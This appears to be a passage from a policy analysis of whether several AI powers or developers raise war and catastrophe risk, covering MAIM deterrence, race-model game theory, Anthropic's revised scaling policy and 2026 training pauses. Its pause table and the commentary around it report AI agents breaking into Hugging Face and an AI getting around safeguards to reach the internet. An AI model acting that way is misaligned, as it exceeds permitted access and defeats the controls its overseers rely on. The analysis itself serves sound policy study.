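The other assumption is that a world with one power never goes back to having several. If a world with several powers has a 1% chance each year of passing to one, and a world with one power has a 3% chance of passing back, then in the long run the world has one power only a quarter of the time. On Waltz's view, the chance of passing back is the larger of the two. The disagreement is partly about words, because Waltz's reasons for expecting one-power dominance to end quickly apply to a sole great power that other states can still defy, while the drift argument needs something closer to a singleton.

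Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suspects that a single power seems the natural end point partly because one authority that keeps everyone safe is easier to imagine than a thousand arrangements that together do the same. People who argue that the world drifts towards a single power cite the Holy Roman Empire, which contained about 300 more or less sovereign states in 1648, where there are now only a handful. Yet the number of states in the world has grown since the European empires broke up, and United Nations membership has risen from 51 in 1945 to 193. Mergers among small states are also weak evidence about great powers, since Europe had several great powers throughout.

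In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a forecast much like the drift argument. He expected that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseen happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or come under a single government with a monopoly on all major weapons. None of this happened. Even in 2000, when the United States had no equal, it could not have disarmed Russia or China.

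Russell's defenders reply that he was unlucky, and that the true chance of a nuclear war or a world government by 2000 was perhaps one half. Even then, he was overconfident. If his proviso about unforeseen events left a 10% chance of neither, the outcome favours someone who had said 50% by five to one. His defenders also argue that he did not foresee how little the basic military situation would change. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody could reliably shoot down a large number of missiles, so leaders had time to learn that a nuclear war could not be won. This is a reason to expect the yearly chance of a takeover to shrink while weapons stay much the same and to jump when a new one appears.

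### Which of these premises hold for AI powers

The count of pairs applies to any set of actors. If China and each of the five leading American developers were poles, there would be 15 pairs, compared with one, the United States and China, if Washington could command its companies. In the first case, governments would have to manage many more relationships, some of them with companies that have no embassies, no tradition of arms control and no army to display.

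Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on governments having limited attention, and AI may remove that limit. A government with enough AI analysts could watch twenty rivals as closely as it now watches one. Adding powers would then create more pairs without reducing the attention paid to each, so each of the 28 pairs among eight powers might be as dangerous as the single pair in a two-power world.

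AI probably makes rivals more uncertain about each other's strength. Before the First World War, Britain could count German battleships under construction, and Germany needed about three years to answer HMS Dreadnought with a similar ship. Rivals cannot count unreleased AI models this way. Waltz's claim that two powers watch each other and adjust in time depends on each being able to see what the other is building. Mearsheimer prefers a state's own arms to alliances, but arms take time to build, and a follower that trails by a few months can lose much of its position before a new data centre is finished.

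Faster change also makes Copeland's worry more pressing. If relative strength can shift in a year, a state that sees itself falling behind has less time to wait for the trend to reverse, and Wohlforth's confidence that nobody could catch up for decades is harder to share. Christensen and Snyder's work implies that leaders who think AI favours the attacker, even if they are wrong, may tie themselves to reckless allies, as leaders did in 1914.

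Older theories gave territory great weight, and Mearsheimer thought that oceans largely stop great powers from conquering distant regions. A cyber attack crosses an ocean easily, but soldiers would still have to be shipped across it to seize and hold a data centre. Distance would therefore protect a country better against occupation than against sabotage.

Nuclear weapons have upset this debate before. According to *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966), traditional theorists thought several powers were more stable than two, other things being equal, while arms-control theorists generally saw each additional independent nuclear power as a direct threat to stability. The traditional theorists were thinking of armies that took months to mobilise and alliances that could shift in the meantime. With nuclear missiles, each additional power meant another government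 that could start a catastrophe within an hour.

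## Could several AI powers deter one another?

Several AI powers could probably deter one another from war, but mainly because some of them have nuclear weapons. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project are a weaker deterrent, because they work only if a government can tell how close the rival is to superintelligence and is willing to risk war to stop the rival. A third power makes such threats less dependable, because an attacker becomes harder to identify and each power can wait for another to act. Preparing to survive a rival's lead requires less guesswork, but it fails if the lead is large enough for the rival to disarm everyone else.

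### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence among AI powers is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

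Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power threatens to disable any rival project that could give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project endangers other states even if the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, because the rival can then dictate to everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may threaten the whole world.

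They most fear fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A threatened state could respond in steps. It would start with espionage, then covertly interfere with the project, then openly launch cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically attack data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want large data centres built far from cities.

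They believe this standoff already exists and that governments only need to recognise it. They want it to delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that opens its projects to rivals is less likely to be attacked. They don't want the standoff to last for decades.

### Would the threat work?

MAIM works only if rivals can see dangerous projects, know when a project has become dangerous, can disable it, and are willing to act. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, criticised the proposal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later summarised their objections and suggested an alternative.

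A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the important progress is in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

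In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the agreed limits. Governments might accept this more readily than human inspectors, who would learn secrets in the process. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and if a state refused inspection, its rivals would not know whether it was keeping to the limits.

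Damaging data centres would not necessarily stop a project either. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost a total of several hundred billion dollars. Mazarr and colleagues reply that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary.

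Cyberattacks seem the more realistic threat, but their effects would probably be temporary. A developer that loses a training run can usually restart from a saved copy, and it will look harder for intruders afterwards. If each attack delays the project by three weeks, a rival that is six months behind needs eight or nine successful attacks to catch up, and the developer may learn to stop them after three or four.

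It is also unclear when a rival should attack. Suppose AI systems do 20% of a company's research this year, 50% next year and 80% the year after. A rival that attacks at 20% will seem reckless, and one that waits for 100% may act too late. At every point in between, the company can say it has taken only one more small step. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand such steps, at different speeds in different fields. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to separate destabilising projects from ordinary services, but they leave it to states to judge which projects pose an unacceptable risk.

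Finally, a rival has to believe the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention three precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States held back both times and both countries got the bomb. The third precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, but Iran went on enriching uranium. These cases suggest that governments will use covert sabotage to slow a rival down but are much more reluctant to attack a great power openly.

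### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mazarr's most important criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because each side had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, both sides must stand ready to attack first. A nuclear power can wait for better information because its submarines will still be able to retaliate next week. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, because a superintelligence might be able to stop any later attack. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading.

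The two threats also differ in how much a state loses by ignoring them. A nuclear aggressor loses its cities, but a state whose AI project fails loses only the money and time it spent. Suppose a monopoly on superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The government can expect to gain 10 − 5 = 5, so it goes ahead. If failure also led to a nuclear attack, with a loss of 1,000, the government would expect to lose 895.

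A project is harder to deter if the people running it believe that the winner takes everything. If monopoly were worth only 20, the project would have an expected value of 2 − 5 = −3, and the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter it. With a prize of 100, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter the project.

That belief also makes rivals more willing to attack. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units by attacking, counting the risk of war, and the attack has a 70% chance of working. If the rival would lose 100 units should the project succeed, it should attack once it thinks the project is about 29% likely to succeed, since 0.29 × 0.7 × 100 is about 20. If it would lose only 25, it should never attack. So a larger expected prize makes the threat of sabotage more credible but less of a deterrent. The danger is greatest when both sides exaggerate the prize. In *The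 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

Nuclear weapons would still limit what the winner could do. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

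By contrast, the blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only buy time, and that a state without a comparable AI base will not be able to improve its arsenal fast enough to keep it safe. If the post is right, states with small arsenals and little compute would probably lose their protection first. A world with several nuclear powers could then be left with two, those able to hide their weapons from each other's AI.

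Nuclear deterrence also leaves a lot unprotected. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly, which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals with cyber weapons or drones without threatening their nuclear forces. A government is unlikely to risk nuclear retaliation against its cities over lost markets and hacked ministries. Several AI powers could therefore deter conquest while one of them still gained influence over the others.

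### Three or more powers

Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptable. This suggests that more rivals would strengthen deterrence, but more rivals also create several problems.

The victim of sabotage has to work out who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which gives attackers cover. Suppose a run fails and the government thinks there is a 60% chance that someone sabotaged it. If only one rival is capable of this, the government can be 60% sure that rival was responsible. With two equally suspect rivals, the figure drops to 30% for each, and with four to 15%. A government that retaliates only when it is more than half sure would act only in the first case. A third power might even sabotage a project in the hope that the victim blames someone else.

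Enforcement also burdens whoever carries it out, while every rival benefits. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each rival gains 100 if the project is stopped, and whoever stops it loses 20. A single rival would act. If there are several, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 20% chance that nobody else acts, because acting loses 20 and waiting then loses an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20. With two rivals, each therefore holds back 20% of the time, and nobody acts 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

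The table extends this to more powers. Its last column shows a different danger, mistaken attacks, and assumes that each power has a 1% chance each year of launching one against each of the others.

| Powers | Rivals that could stop a project | Chance each holds back | Chance nobody acts | Chance of a mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 4% | 6% |
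| 4 | 3 | 45% | 9% | 11% |
| 6 | 5 | 67% | 13% | 26% |

With more powers, there is a greater risk that no one attacks a dangerous project and that someone attacks a harmless one. The costs and the 1% are invented, and rivals that talked to one another could agree on who should act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, which would let rivals share the responsibility. Even so, the table shows why deterrence that works between two powers may not work among six.

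A third power would also gain if the other two sabotaged each other. Suppose two leaders are level and a third power is nine months behind. If sabotage sets each leader back a year, the third power ends up three months ahead. Knowing this, the leaders might leave each other alone. That would be good for peace, but it would remove much of the threat that is supposed to prevent a monopoly.

Retaliation in kind also works badly against a power that has little AI to lose. A nuclear-armed state with few data centres, such as Russia, could interfere with American or Chinese projects while having no comparable projects of its own to target. The victim would have to threaten something else, which would make a wider conflict more likely. MAIM is a theory about states and does not fit companies well. If several American developers counted as poles, they could not lawfully sabotage one another, and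 their own government would decide any serious dispute between them.

Nuclear planners already face the problem of a third power. For decades the United States and Russia could aim for roughly equal arsenals. New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, did not cover China and expired in February 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and in 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress advised the United States to prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time. China has refused to join talks on limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

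Three powers cannot all be as strong as their two rivals combined. If the United States and Russia have 1,550 warheads each and China has 1,000, the United States needs 2,550 to match the other two combined. Russia then needs 3,550 and China 6,100. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate doesn't need to match its rivals, but enough of its weapons must survive a joint attack by the other two, which is harder than surviving an attack by one. AI powers that tried to protect their data centres against every combination of rivals would face the same difficulty.

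### Surviving a rival's lead

Several RAND researchers would rather help each side cope with a rival's progress than have it threaten to stop that progress. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy calls for a more resilient AI industry and counters to new weapons. It aims to avoid disaster and keep American options open however the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr proposes a similar alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence on the other, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr wants AI facilities dispersed, concealed and backed up so that no first strike could destroy them. He compares this with the secure second-strike capability that kept the peace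 during the Cold War.

These strategies have an advantage when there are many powers, because a country that protects its power grid doesn't need to know who might attack it and can't leave the job to someone else. The protection works against accidents and criminals as well as states.

But they are difficult to combine with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, and suggest an understanding against fortifying them, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. If one power relies on sabotage while another disperses and hardens its data centres, the first may take the hardening as preparation for a monopoly. Governments would have to choose the same approach, or at least explain why they chose different ones.

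The choice depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Mazarr thinks AI will remain better at some things than others, and discoveries will take years to turn into products and weapons. If so, each side has time to adapt to the other's advances. If an intelligence explosion made one side vastly more capable within months, a hardened power grid might not help much. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is sensible while the speed is unknown, because the preparations are useful in a slow transition and do little harm in a fast one.

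Kreps proposes a third approach, getting through the transition faster. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals have or intend. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and thinks governments could then use it to model the consequences of a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders before they misjudged one another.

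Whether faster AI development reduces the risk of war depends on what causes the danger. If uncertainty creates a 1% chance of a major war each year, shortening the uncertain period from 20 years to 10 cuts the total risk from about 18% to about 10%. But if developing AI twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, because governments have half as long to understand each advance, the total stays at about 18%. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that the speed of competition is the danger. He also predicts that AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If so, little would remain of the interval Kreps wants to shorten.

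Kreps's argument also relies heavily on the assumption that governments and leading companies can observe one another's progress through published tests, the scale of training and similar signs. The nuclear rivalry became easier to manage in the 1960s partly because satellites let each side count the other's missiles, and building missiles faster would not have had that effect. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if others keep theirs secret.

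### The race as a game

RAND researchers have also used game theory to study when rivals would choose to slow down. Root modelled the choice between cooperating with a rival and sabotaging it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a simpler choice, in which two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate by spending less on reducing risks, without knowing what the other will do. In the model, one of them is certain to reach AGI first.

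In the model, the country that wins the race receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning is x, which is below one half.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, so its expected payoff is 60. If one is careful while the other accelerates, the careful country's expected payoff when c is 10 is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 30. The table gives one country's payoffs for two values of c.

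| Cost of added risk | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Careful | 60 | 30 |
| c = 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| c = 30 | Careful | 60 | 10 |
| c = 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, accelerating pays more whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does best to copy its rival, so both being careful is stable and so is both accelerating. The general rule is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

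(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other is careful, which here is 0.25 × 80 = 20. Persuading both governments that the loss from the risk exceeds 20 would therefore change the game. It would not guarantee cooperation, because in this example a country would still do better by being careful only if it thought the chance that the other would be careful was above two thirds.

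Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to later work, but the example can be extended by assuming that an accelerating country is three times as likely to win as each careful one. With three countries, each must be about 82% confident that each of the others will be careful before being careful is its better choice. With five, it must be about 86% confident. A larger group needs more trust in every member because a single country that accelerates harms everyone.

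Repetition can help. Suppose the countries choose again every year until AGI arrives, and each threatens to accelerate for good if the other does so once. If their yearly returns from ordinary AI are the same either way, this threat keeps both careful as long as

c > (chance that AGI arrives this year) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With c at 10, cooperation holds while the yearly chance of AGI is below 50% and breaks down above it. As AGI gets closer, a country has less to fear from future punishment and more to gain from a final sprint. This is a reason to make agreements early, while AGI still seems some way off. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

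The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks. RAND's exercises with people suggest that this is probably its least realistic feature.

### The Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior American national security officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and advise the president during a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts took part in ten exercises about an AI-generated virus.

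Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the exercise that bears most directly on deterrence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a test that it said amounted to AGI, and wanted the government's help.

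Participants could not be sure that the Chinese timetable was realistic or that the company's system was AGI, and they had to judge both claims before they could decide what to do. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and what it could do with that advantage.

Participants' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up their own country's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some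 of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

This is a problem for MAIM, because a threat deters only if the other side can predict when it will be carried out. To guess how Washington would respond to its programme, the Chinese government would have to know which of these people the president listened to. Mazarr expects the gradual progress of AI to be obvious enough to calm leaders on both sides, but the participants disagreed sharply despite having the same briefing.

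The evidence is limited. Everyone in Two Moonshots played an American official, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would react. Girven, who helped write the report on the virus exercises, says they are meant to prepare for decisions, not predict them. People may also be bolder in a simulation than when a mistake could start a war. But a real crisis would probably leave officials with even less time to settle their disagreement, and Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice also depended on how long they thought they had to act.

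## Do more AI developers mean more risk of disaster?

More AI developers probably do mean more risk, for two reasons. When several developers are close to the front, each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, and this danger grows with the number of serious contenders. The risk of misuse also grows with the number of people who hold a dangerous system, even if they are far behind the front. However, extra teams lower the risk in one version of the best-known model of AI races, and defences that stopped nine attacks in ten would offset a tenfold increase in holders.

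The number of developers competing to build the most advanced AI and the number of people who have a copy of it can move in opposite directions. If two leading laboratories merged and then published their best model, there would be one fewer competitor, but thousands more people would have the model.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

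Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.9, while another has 0.5 and 0.3. Their scores, capability minus safety, are −0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker and more reckless team wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team in the race as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 5, it helps only a fifth as much.

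Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins. With n equal teams that chance is 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The two balance when

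s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding rivals leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but reduces the cost, because each team is less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

### What the teams know about one another

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by dropping to just under 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to the runner-up, more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where the runner-up would have to drop below 0.2 to win and would gain nothing by doing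 so. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The average lead over the second-best team shrinks as the number of teams grows, from a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams to a sixth with five.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, so strong teams feel secure and only weak ones take risks. When capability matters a lot, adding teams then makes the world safer, because five teams are much less likely than two to all be weak. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

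| Importance of capability (µ) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this table, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They concluded that groups should build trust and, in most cases, merge. Splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another.

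Today's industry is closest to the last column, where extra teams always raise the risk. Developers publish test scores, outsiders rank each new model, and everyone has a fair idea of who is ahead, at least among released models.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, one developer wins the race, and only that developer can cause a disaster. Real developers sell competing systems, so coming first is less of an advantage than in the model, but more systems could go wrong.

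Later work disagrees about who suffers when things go wrong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster means assuming that the disaster hurts them all equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but may lose everything they have gained while their rivals carry on. If precautions mainly protect the company that takes them, competition does less damage to safety.

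The size of a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone from racing. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides race however large the catastrophe would be. Intuitively, if a rival is going to deploy an AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe anyway, a player who deploys an equally risky AI first faces the same 20%, so only the prize affects the decision. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model had a more hopeful result because a country that held back did reduce the danger. Whether the risk deters racing therefore depends largely on whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer or only changes who causes the accident.

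*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government's help. In its model, each firm continuously chooses a speed, from a full stop to top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the point that safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level, they both pause when they are slightly beyond that point and both race when they are far beyond it. This is probably because the risk rises more and more slowly the further they go, so a firm that is already far beyond the safe point adds little risk by continuing. The firms count only their own lost profits, so their pauses may be shorter than the public would want.

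When a race lasts for some time, secrecy can make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows with a two-firm game by Fudenberg and Koh. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so knowledge of capabilities can only tempt it to take more risk. When firms choose repeatedly, each also needs to see that the other is still holding back. OpenAI has a related complaint. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

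*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three reasons why a developer might hurry: it discounts the future, it ignores the harm a disaster would do to others, and it wants to beat its competitors. A monopolist would still have the first two reasons, so a monopoly would not remove the danger. The paper cites a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

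Competition sometimes increases spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build products on it. Competition among the product makers generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the model supplier may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of its precautions. These results apply better to harms that customers notice, such as toxic output, than to a catastrophe that has never happened.

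People in the laboratory also behave much as the racing models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to make more unsafe choices. If companies respond the same way, a race with more developers would be riskier because more of them would be behind.

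### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that promise. The company now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It gives the racing argument that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid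 slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy that replaced the promise looks much like the 2013 model, because a bigger lead allows more time for safety. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that its AI is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are taking strong precautions, it will match them, delaying until it can. If neither condition holds, the policy does not require it to delay.

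One critic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic answered part of the criticism in April by clarifying that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.

The policy's history is also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way companies come to adopt each other's practices. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A monopoly would have no other company to copy or lose staff to. But Amodei accepts that commercial pressure on safety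 is real, and that a careful company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition made restraint impossible, nobody would have paused after February. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did, more than once.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Model training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
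| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, one of them involving its model Claude Mythos 5 |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An AI got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei |

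Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the first of these pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic's summer pause as the second by a leading laboratory. The companies said the later pauses set them back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's claim that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Both companies were calling for shared limits at the time, so they had a reason to stress the disadvantages of acting alone.

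Three of the four pauses followed a failure in the company's own systems. Another breach would have hurt that company first, so stopping to fix the problem was partly in its own interest, as in the models where careless developers bear their own losses. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

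The November delay was also limited. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that smaller research projects continued, every current model stayed on sale and the newest two had come out only three weeks earlier. The delay was six weeks, about a fifth of the 6.5 months by which the Institute for Progress thinks American laboratories lead Chinese ones. Anthropic could wait that long without falling behind Chinese laboratories, though perhaps not without falling behind OpenAI or Google, which kept updating their models.

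Anthropic's own policy gives a rough idea of how much caution competition removes. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposes a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic itself will try 14 days, less than a quarter of the proposed delay, though it may extend that.

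Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect it to lose its place. This is weak evidence, because rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated all weekend.

None of this isolates the effect of the number of developers. That would require comparing the same industry with two leading companies and with ten. The events of 2026 show that companies with close rivals can stop for some weeks, but one of them cited its rivals as the reason it would not promise to stop for longer.

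### Misuse by any one holder

Racing could end tomorrow and the danger of misuse would remain. Suppose each holder of a sufficiently powerful AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or through recklessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999^(holders × years)

If each AI developer had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be about 5% with 5 developers, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. The 0.1% is invented, but a smaller figure would give the same pattern over a longer time.

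The formula assumes that the holders are independent and equally dangerous, and that the world has no defences. In the table's middle column, every holder's risk depends on whether anyone can cause a catastrophe with this AI. There is a 50% chance that nobody can, and a 50% chance that each holder's yearly risk is 0.2%, so the average is still 0.1%. The last column keeps the original risk but assumes that defences stop nine attempts in ten.

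| Holders | Original assumptions | Shared unknown | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 39% |

Shared uncertainty lowers the risk only slightly for small groups but halves it for the largest one. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He is right that the 0.1% is not a constant, but his argument would make the 500-holder world acceptably safe only if nearly all 500 chose well.

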